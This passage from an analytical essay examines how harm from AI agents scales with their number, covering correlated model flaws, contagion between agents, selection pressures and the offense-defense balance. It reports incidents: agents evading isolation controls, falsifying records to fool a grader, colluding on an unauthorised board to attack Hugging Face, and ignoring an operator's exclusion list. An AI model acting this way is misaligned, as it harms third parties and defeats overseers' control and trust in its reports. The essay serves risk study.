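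The share of incidents that gets reported could be very low for agents. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. A database built from victims' complaints or press reports would have missed both. Reports can also arrive late. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so any count made in the spring would have missed it.

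#### Self-driving cars and the missing miles

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies whose total use is recorded well enough to calculate an incident rate. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports.

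The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the official records had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for late reports raised it only to 0.20. Press coverage seems to depend on how newsworthy a crash is, so it is a poor measure of how many crashes there are.

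Dividing by distance also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant. A trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed, so this is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

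#### Six phases in place of a rate

Most AI systems have no equivalent of those mileage records. Abraham and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach that health agencies used during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were too unreliable for precise estimates but governments still had to act. Instead of calculating a rate, experts judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none has happened.
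2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls don't exist yet.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to reduce it have achieved little.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
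6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

Each phase calls for a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits, so misidentifying the phase could lead to the wrong policy. An automatic classification of media reports was nearly useless for identifying phases. For self-driving cars, the phases calculated from the database matched those from the official records in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

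Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from the same reports. From the locations and companies in the database, they could see when Waymo began testing in California, when Cruise joined it and when Cruise left. But these are changes in exposure, so inferring a change in risk from them requires a further assumption, such as that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous.

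Without a count of the tasks agents perform, it is hard to tell which phase they are in. *Scheming in the wild* records a 4.9-fold rise in monthly reports, while IDC's figures for 2025 and 2026 imply that the number of active agents grows only about 1.4-fold in four months. The difference could indicate rapid expansion, but if busier agents or better reporting account for it, the phase might still be "rare occurrence". Expert judgement can narrow the possibilities, but it can't replace the missing count.

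A rough proxy can be useful where no official denominator exists. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub as the proxy and adjusted for media attention. The adjusted figures rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. Stein's counts of tool downloads could serve as a similar proxy for agents.

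A good denominator for agents would also separate tasks by circumstance. Some miles are more dangerous than others, but danger may vary far more between tasks, as the difference between one in 23,500 and 82% suggests. A developer that reported only its total number of tasks could halve its apparent rate by adding an equal number of trivial ones. A count of the tasks in which an agent had live access, lacked a permitted way to finish and kept going would be a much better guide to expected harm.

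## When agents do not fail independently

In Anthropic's July review, four of the six harmful runs attacked the same company, because four agents made the same mistake about its name. Harmful acts can cluster like this when they have a common cause, such as a flaw in one model, or when harm spreads from one agent to another. For a given rate per agent, a common cause affects only how the acts cluster, but harm that spreads between agents also raises the expected number of acts.

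### How a common cause changes the odds

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used model has a hidden flaw, which would give each of a million agents a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful act in a year. Without the flaw, the agents do no harm. Each agent's overall chance is then 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. That is the same rate as in the earlier example of a million independent agents, but the outcomes are very different:

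| | Independent agents | Agents with a possible shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harmful acts in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | about 1% |
| Number if there are any | usually 1 or 2 | about 100 |

A support team that can handle a few incidents a year would be enough for the independent agents. With the shared flaw, the same team would almost certainly have no incidents to handle, but in the bad case it would face about 100.

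A year without harm is also more informative when agents might share a flaw. If the agents are independent, together they have the same 63% chance of causing harm next year as they had this year. But a million agents with the shared flaw would almost certainly have caused harm within a year, so a year without harm practically rules out the flaw, unless it needs a trigger that hasn't occurred yet.

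The standard deviation measures how far the yearly count typically falls from its average. Its square, the variance, is:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between any two agents, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. The formula comes from scoring each agent 1 or 0, as in the derivation of *Np*. One agent's score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the total score of *N* independent agents has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. A million agents form almost a trillion such pairs, so even a small correlation can add a lot of variance in a large population.

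With a million agents and a *p* of one in 10,000, the expected number of harmful acts is 100. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 10, and most years have between 80 and 120 harmful acts. If *r* is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,000. Since the count can't go below zero, its distribution has to be very lopsided. For example, a 1% chance of a flaw that makes one agent in 100 do harm would produce these figures. There would be a 99% chance of no harmful acts and a 1% chance of about 10,000.

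With a correlation of 0.01, the chance that any given agent does harm rises to about 1% after another agent has done so, which is 100 times the usual rate. Even the correlation in the table above, where *r* is about 0.0001, raises the standard deviation from 1 to 10. No test of a few thousand agents could detect a correlation that small.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result about bad years in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance per year of costing $100 per agent, and unrelated failures cost an average of $1 per agent per year. The expected annual loss is $2 per agent, but the average over the worst 5% of years is $21. If the same $2 came entirely from independent failures, the worst 5% of years would also average about $2 per agent in a large population, because the agents' losses would average out. With the shared fault, adding agents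 does not reduce the $21. These figures are illustrative, as are the paper's own parameters, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating real ones the central open problem.

### How similar different models are

Running agents on different models can reduce the risk that a single flaw affects them all, but how much depends on whether the models have different flaws. Most of the evidence on this is about wrong answers, because harmful acts are too rare to compare across many models.

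In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would give 33%. Among the 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Buying models from two suppliers may therefore give a firm less diversity than it expects.

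Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded sensibly to a mispriced asset, they found that what remained was more alike among more capable models. Averaging over any number of models could cut the variance of these remainders by only about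 half, and four models would achieve three-quarters of that reduction.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no clear effect of two models coming from the same company, but with only 21 pairs of models they could easily have missed an effect.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such figures show that models are unusually alike. If two unrelated students both fail the hardest questions in an exam, their results will be correlated even though neither copied. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But difficulty is estimated from which questions the models get wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models looked unrelated, and the similarity appeared only when other companies' models were included.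 The data can't show whether the questions are hard for any model or these models share a weakness.

This dispute matters less to the number of simultaneous failures than it seems to, because a situation that is hard for every model is also a common cause of failure. It matters more to the choice of remedy, because switching to another model helps with a weakness that only some models have, but not with a situation that is too hard for all of them.

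A bigger gap in the evidence is that these researchers gave every model the same questions, whereas a million agents usually do different tasks. Shared weaknesses lead to simultaneous harm only if many agents meet the same situation at about the same time, as they might during a market crash. In a market simulation by Ross and colleagues, whether the agents' similarity helped or did damage depended on whether their shared information was right. Prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then the researchers showed every agent commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it really was. With only language models trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline.

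Agents can share cloud providers as well as models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that many critical functions depend on a few providers, so agents running different models could still lose service at the same time.

### Many models or one

Dividing agents among several models makes a simultaneous failure less likely but makes it more likely that at least one model is bad. Suppose a million agents use a number of models equally, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes one in 100 of its agents do harm:

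| Models in use | Expected harmful acts | Chance that at least one model has the flaw | Harmful acts per flawed model | Chance that at least half the agents have the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 1,000 | about 1 in 40 million |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 100 | practically zero |

Diversity is clearly better when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If agents run hospital pharmacies, patients can go to other hospitals when 100 failures are scattered across the country, but 10,000 failures on the same day could leave patients with nowhere else to go. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model to guard against this kind of failure.

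Using many different models could increase the risk of a catastrophe that a single agent could cause. If each model independently had a 1% chance of being flawed, and every flawed model would eventually cause a catastrophe, going from one model to 100 would raise the risk from 1% to 63%. In that case, it would be safer for everyone to use the best model and to concentrate testing on it. Diversity would help if the catastrophe required a large share of all agents to act together.

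Most alternatives are also worse than the best model. If the best model has a 1% chance of the flaw and nine others each have a 3% chance, replacing it with an equal mix of all ten raises the expected number of harmful acts from 100 to 280.

Replacing models has a similar effect to using several at once. An owner who uses one model at a time but switches to a new one every month would go through 60 in five years. If each model independently had a 1% chance of having the flaw, there would be a 45% chance that at least one had it.

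### When one agent draws in others

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further agents that one harmful agent draws into harmful behaviour. If *R* is 0.5, 100 initial cases lead to 50 more, those lead to 25 more, and so on, for a total of 200. In general, as long as *R* is below 1, each initial case leads on average to this many cases in total:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

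The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *p* counts only agents that turn harmful on their own, the expected number of harmful agents is *Np*/(1 − *R*). A million agents with a one-in-a-million chance each and an *R* of 0.9 would produce an average of ten harmful agents instead of one. The chance of at least one harmful agent remains 63%, because harm can't spread until some agent starts it.

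*R* is the number of agents a harmful agent reaches multiplied by the chance that each one follows. If it reaches ten and each has an 8% chance of following, *R* is 0.8 and each initial case leads to five in total. If it reaches 12, *R* is 0.96 and the total is 25, so a 20% increase in contacts multiplies the harm by five. If each agent deals with more others as the population grows, expected harm can grow much faster than *N*. This is one way a critical population size like the one in Crawley and Tanaka's theory can arise.

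When *R* is above 1, each round of cases is larger than the last, and spread can sustain itself until it runs short of unaffected agents. In a large network with random contacts, Nagaraj and Lee give the share of agents that a major outbreak reaches, *S*, as the solution to:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*)

If each affected agent initially affects an average of 1.1 others (*R* = 1.1), the outbreak eventually reaches 18% of all agents. That share rises to 58% when *R* is 1.5 and 80% when it is 2. A small increase in *R* can therefore take an outbreak from a handful of agents to a large part of the population. Some outbreaks die out early even when *R* is above 1, especially if a few agents do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R* in a simulated population of agents and found that it fell below 1 as unaffected agents became scarce.

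Agents may be more likely to continue harmful work than to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four model setups in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents did harm in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When given a record of unsafe work under way and told to continue, they did harm in 40% to 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when asked directly to do the same harm, so an agent that refuses a harmful request may still finish what another agent began.

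If 40% of agents that saw harmful work joined in and passed it on, each would need to reach only three others for *R* to exceed 1. But Wu and colleagues didn't observe an outbreak, and they gave agents artificial records presented as the agents' own earlier work, which are probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger. They also point out that their baseline was too small to measure how rarely agents start such behaviour. An agent with no harmful acts in 20 scenarios could have a true rate as high as 14%.

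Agents can also amplify harm by reacting to one another, without copying a specific act. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that each take on a fraction *λ* of their peers' average harm, and find that total harm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *λ*), the same formula as for *R*. They stress that a constant *λ* only amplifies harm from another source. But agents may rely on one another more in a crisis. If *λ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor rises from 2 to 10, and total harm increases fivefold even if the agents run on unrelated models.

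### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents drawing one another into harm occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 8, OpenAI began tests in which tens of thousands of agents tried to exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but one set up an unauthorised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and some experimented with falsifying their records, apparently to fool an automatic grader.

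Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, the 700 attackers were about 2% of the total, so a random group of 533 would include about 12 attackers, but this one included at least 480.

Most of the agents on the board had found it while looking for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. So a strong common cause was already acting on the agents before they exchanged any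 messages, and many might have misbehaved without any contact.

Contact between agents clearly mattered too. According to OpenAI, one agent stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, but resumed after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, so this was value divergence, not an honest error. Those that joined did so because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent whose reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it," combined the common cause with the influence of others.

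Working together also let the agents do things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. The harm from 700 cooperating agents was therefore not simply 700 times the harm from one.

The incident doesn't provide an estimate of *R*. One message on a board can reach many readers, and many agents found the board for themselves, so it is hard to tell which agent drew in which. It is also unclear whether the attack would have died out on its own. Many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13.

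The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mention. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and these agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they can't rule out that the model deceived them.

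The number of agents on the board is probably reliable because it comes from a simple search of the records. The account of their motives is less certain because it depends more on the AI analysis.

Ordinary agents work under stronger safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure in this test, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. But a population of agents a hundred times as large would cancel out a hundredfold reduction. The safeguards would probably also reduce *R*, since an agent less willing to start an attack may also be less willing to join one, but OpenAI did not report that separately.

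When many agents misbehave within a few hours, it will often be difficult to tell whether they influenced one another or faced the same problem. Nagaraj and Lee expect regulators to have the same difficulty. The distinction matters because cutting communication between agents stops only their influence on one another. Replacing the unsolvable tasks in the OpenAI test would have removed a reason to attack, but it would not have made the agents any less ready to follow one another.

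### Selection among copied agents

Harm can also spread without any contact between agents, if people copy the harmful ones more often. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will apply to AI because it needs only three conditions:

1. **Variation:** agents differ in their behaviour.
2. **Retention:** later agents resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness:** some kinds of agent spread more than others.

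He expects agents with weaker constraints to spread because they have more options. An agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus others, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner, and competitors will copy it.

A small advantage can make a harmful setup common if the advantage lasts. Suppose 1% of agents have a setup that is 100 times as harmful as the usual one, and the number of agents with that setup grows 10% faster each month because it gets more work done. After two years, 9% of agents have it, and the average rate of harm is five times its starting level. After four years, half of them have it, and the average is 25 times its starting level. No individual agent has become more dangerous, and the total number of agents need not have changed.

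Selection can also favour safety. If a reckless agent deletes its owner's files, the owner will stop using it and warn others. The danger is greatest when the owner benefits and someone else is harmed, as with an agent that wins contracts by deceiving competitors' customers. Developers can withdraw a bad setup much faster than natural selection can remove a harmful gene, if they notice it and control the copies.

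Hendrycks's argument is theoretical. His prediction that the most influential AIs will be selfish goes further than these conditions require, and it depends on competition being strong enough to overwhelm safety measures. OpenAI does describe a form of selection inside training. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. This shows that rewards can favour unwanted behaviour within one model, but not that customers will favour it among competing agents.

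### Harm from agents that each behave acceptably

A group of agents can do harm even when no member commits a harmful act. Suppose a housing office can process 50,000 appeals a year, and filing one used to take a tenant a weekend. Now 100,000 tenants each ask an agent to file a reasonable appeal. Every agent does what its user wants and follows the rules, but the office falls a year behind and some people lose their homes while they wait. With 40,000 agents, there would have been no harm. The rate *p* is zero for every agent in both cases, so *Np* is zero too. Großmann uses a similar example to argue that institutions often depend on the effort it takes to use them.

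Sharing an algorithm can also make a group's decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker than the alternative. An employer may gain by switching to the most accurate ranking of applicants, but if every employer switches, they will all undervalue the same good applicants. The pricing algorithms in the German petrol market are another example, since each worked as intended and drivers still paid more.

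Hammond and colleagues add that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users want incompatible things. Two agents that negotiate hard for their users may draw them into a damaging dispute that neither wanted. Mistakes that would be tolerable in one agent can also compound when other agents build on its work.

Experiments provide some support for the idea that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform could push a population towards the opposite of its members' own default position. Großmann acknowledges that none of these experiments showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned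 to begin with, so some of the harm may have come from flaws that tests of single agents had missed.

For this kind of harm, testers need to measure how the total changes as more agents use the same office, market or network. They can do this only by running many agents together, and a better estimate of *p* doesn't help. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were still testing their systems in isolation.

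## Whether well-behaved agents offset harmful ones

Agents can limit the harm that other agents do. If one agent in 100,000 is harmful, a billion agents include 10,000 harmful ones, but the rest could detect fraud, repair software or report what they see. The ratio of harmful agents to the rest is the same as it would be among a million agents. Human societies have mostly kept working even though they have always included a minority of people with dangerous dispositions.

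This objection to worrying about numbers has four premises:

1. Harmful agents stay a small minority.
2. Well-behaved agents can see harmful ones and stop them.
3. Stopping harm costs no more than causing it.
4. No single agent can do damage that the others cannot undo.

Even if all four are true, total harm can still grow. If defenders stop 99% of harmful acts at every population size, the number that succeed still grows in proportion to the number of agents. Harm per person would grow too, because the number of agents is growing much faster than the number of people they could harm. By contrast, if a country's population and its thefts both grow tenfold, each resident's risk stays the same. If the number of agents grows 28-fold by 2030, as IDC forecasts, harm per person would also grow about 28-fold. To prevent that, defenders would have to stop about 99.96% of harmful acts instead of 99%.

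### The comparison with human dispositions

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and behaviour that conflicts with social or legal norms. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults have it. The estimate depends heavily on whom researchers test and how:

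| Group or method | Estimated prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| All studies of the general population | 4.5% |
| Studies using the Hare checklist | 1.2% |
| Studies using other methods | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% |
| Male prisoners in North America (Hare checklist) | 15.7% |
| Homicide offenders (Hare checklist) | 27.8% |

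The Hare checklist, which many researchers consider the best measure of psychopathy, scores people from 0 to 40 based on an interview and their records. A score of 30 usually counts as psychopathy, but some researchers use 25 for a milder form. Most evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The checklist also gives points for juvenile delinquency and for breaking parole, so prisoners are bound to score somewhat higher than other people.

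Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy from individual studies of the general population range from 0% to 21%. The 1.2% figure for organisations comes from only three studies with 668 people in total, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 3.7%. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* notes that the high estimates may seem disturbing because psychopaths supposedly harm those around them. Related traits are even harder to count, and Sanz-García and colleagues call for research on the prevalence of narcissism and of Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others.

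In a country with 100 million adults, even the low estimate of 1.2% is 1.2 million people, and 4.5% is 4.5 million. Many of them never commit a crime, and the country does not collapse. A population of agents in which one in 100,000 is harmful might seem very safe by comparison.

The comparison is weakest on its first premise, that harmful agents stay a minority. A bad update to a widely used model could raise the share of harmful agents from 1% to 50% overnight, whereas the share of people with psychopathy can't jump like that because millions of people don't change personality at once. People with psychopathy also don't convert most of the people they meet, whereas over 90% of the agents that had spent hours on the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack.

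A low prevalence is also less reassuring if the people or agents with dangerous dispositions have the most power. If the 12.9% figure is roughly right, psychopathy is several times as common in some workplaces as in the community, perhaps because some of its traits help people get ahead there. Owners might similarly give ruthless agents the most access because those agents get results.

### Incentives and institutions

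People can usually live together peacefully without sharing values. Most people who want more money take a job instead of robbing a bank, partly because police, courts and employers make work the better option. Countries with opposed interests also have a reason to bargain, since war harms both sides, and they may fight only when bargaining fails. On this view, an agent with the wrong values would usually behave well if good behaviour served its goals better than bad behaviour.

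Suppose an agent cares only about making money. It can earn $100 honestly or try to earn $150 by fraud, but a fraudulent agent gets nothing if it is caught. Fraud then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one-third. An institution that catches half of all frauds would deter this agent without changing its values. It would not deter an agent that wanted to cause harm for its own sake, but such agents may be rare.

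The argument works less well for agents that don't expect to exist for long. A person who commits fraud risks years of freedom, but an agent that will stop running when its task ends has little to lose from a shutdown. Fining the agent's owner could help, because the owner has a future, but only if the owner can control the agent.

Incentives also deter only the plans that are likely to fail. A capable agent could consider thousands of ways to commit fraud and choose the one with a 2% chance of detection. Most people don't search that hard, because they dislike hurting others or want to fit in, but an agent may lack these motives. A counterargument is that human norms are largely products of institutions, so agents under similar institutions could learn similar norms. Anthropic's replays offer some support for both sides. Opus 4.7 never acted against a company when a note from the operator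 forbade it, but Mythos 5 usually continued despite strong evidence that its target was real.

Bargaining also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the weaker side. An agent that could shut down a hospital's computers might accept a ransom instead, which would avoid the damage but reward the threat. Institutions prevent such extortion among people because they are much stronger than almost any individual, and they would need a similar advantage over agents.

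### When defence keeps up with attack

Most well-behaved agents don't defend against harmful ones. An agent that books flights does nothing to stop another agent from stealing passwords. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that markets undersupply many kinds of safety because the benefits go to everyone, including those who don't pay. If one agent in 100,000 is harmful and one in 1,000 works on defence, there are only 100 defenders per harmful agent. Defenders also have to notice the harm, and neither of the organisations Anthropic reached after its July review had noticed it.

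Whether 100 defenders are enough for each attacker depends on the task. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a contest over software flaws. Both sides search at random. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those that defenders missed. If the software has *V* flaws, defenders find *D* of them and attackers find *A*, the expected number that attackers can use is:

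*A* × (1 − *D*/*V*)

The table applies this formula to software with 1,000 flaws. Defenders always find 100 times as many as attackers do, and both sides grow at the same rate:

| Size of both sides | Flaws defenders find | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 times as large | 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 times as large | 900 | 9 | 0.9 |
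| 10 times as large | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

Growth in the number of attackers and defenders helps the attackers at first, even though defenders outnumber them by a constant ratio. Once defenders have found half of the flaws, further growth helps the defenders, and eventually no flaws are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where attackers can exploit gaps in a thin defensive line until defenders fill them. They expect the pattern to hold for some other conflicts, possibly including defence against drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence.

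The software result assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If agents write new code faster than defenders can check it, defenders may never reach the safe end of the table. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, however, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect the long-term effect to favour defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

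Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but in practice every user has to install the patch. Until they do, the patch can help attackers. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI tool designed to analyse security patches and generate attacks from them.

In August 2026, one person directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model to attack print servers used by schools and offices. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The attack was mainly misuse, although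 the agents also ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid. Defenders elsewhere already knew about the flaws, but that didn't protect organisations that were still vulnerable.

Payment fraud is easier to defend against. Each bank can check its own customers' payments, so the number of checks grows with the number of payments. When one bank recognises a new kind of fraud, others can block it. Defenders don't have to stop every fraud, because the bank can refund the customer and improve its checks if one gets through.

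It's unclear from history how often defence keeps up with offence. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* responds to an argument that inferred a stable balance from the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. It accepts that this suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. For example, if attacks became easier for everyone, deaths could stay constant because countries feared retaliation. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance and that the outcome depends largely on strategy and politics. It makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where it considers some investment in defensive technology very promising.

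### When one success is enough

The fourth premise, that no single agent can do damage that the others cannot undo, is the most important. Suppose one agent in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, and each of those has an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of getting past every defence:

| Agents | Harmful agents | Well-behaved agents per harmful one | Chance of catastrophe per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
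| 1 million | 1 | about 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100 | about 1 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 1 million | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | about 1 million | 99.995% |

The share of harmful agents is the same in every row, but the risk rises from negligible to almost certain. Extra defenders help only if they make each attempt less likely to succeed. To keep the risk at 0.1% with a billion agents, the defenders would have to cut each harmful agent's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

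Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the danger from destructive people depends on their absolute number, not their share of the population. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. If more than one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment, that would be over 8,000 people. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

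Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, policing and global governance are limited, and there are many actors with different motives. He counts as devastation either the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

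Bostrom illustrates the difference between the two kinds of harm. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive, because each bomb takes a new effort and destroys only one place. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The number of capable and willing people is the same, but for the pathogen only one team has to succeed.

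Bostrom also argues that halving the number of willing attackers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% to 10%. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and devastation requires somewhere between one and 1,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if more than 500 attackers are needed, which has a probability of about 10%. If a million people are willing and the range runs from one to a million, the probability is about 5%.

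Reducing the share of harmful agents can still help a lot before the risk becomes that high. In the table, halving the number of harmful agents cuts the risk from 9.5% to 4.9% in a population of 100 million, but only from 99.995% to 99.3% in a population of 10 billion. Better training therefore prevents more catastrophes if developers achieve it while few agents are capable of causing one.

### Criticisms of the vulnerable world hypothesis

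The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who looked for such a trend in 2018 and found no strong one. Sandberg noted that the most destructive weapons require big support teams. That may be less reassuring now, because a few hundred agents can do some of a team's work. They did so in the attack on the print servers, although breaking into computers is far easier than building a weapon of mass destruction.

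A record without disasters is also weak evidence that future discoveries will be safe. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood the chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet.

Nielsen describes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He thinks whether this hypothesis is true depends partly on circumstances that can change. For instance, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immune systems as well as on the virus. A vaccine could therefore make a catastrophic capability manageable, and agents that helped develop the vaccine would be helping to defend against that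 capability.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies and find many dangerous ones in advance. He adds that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed share of humanity, and suggests that totalitarian rule can enlarge it by radicalising people. The number of harmful agents is even less fixed, since it depends on how developers train models and what owners ask of them.

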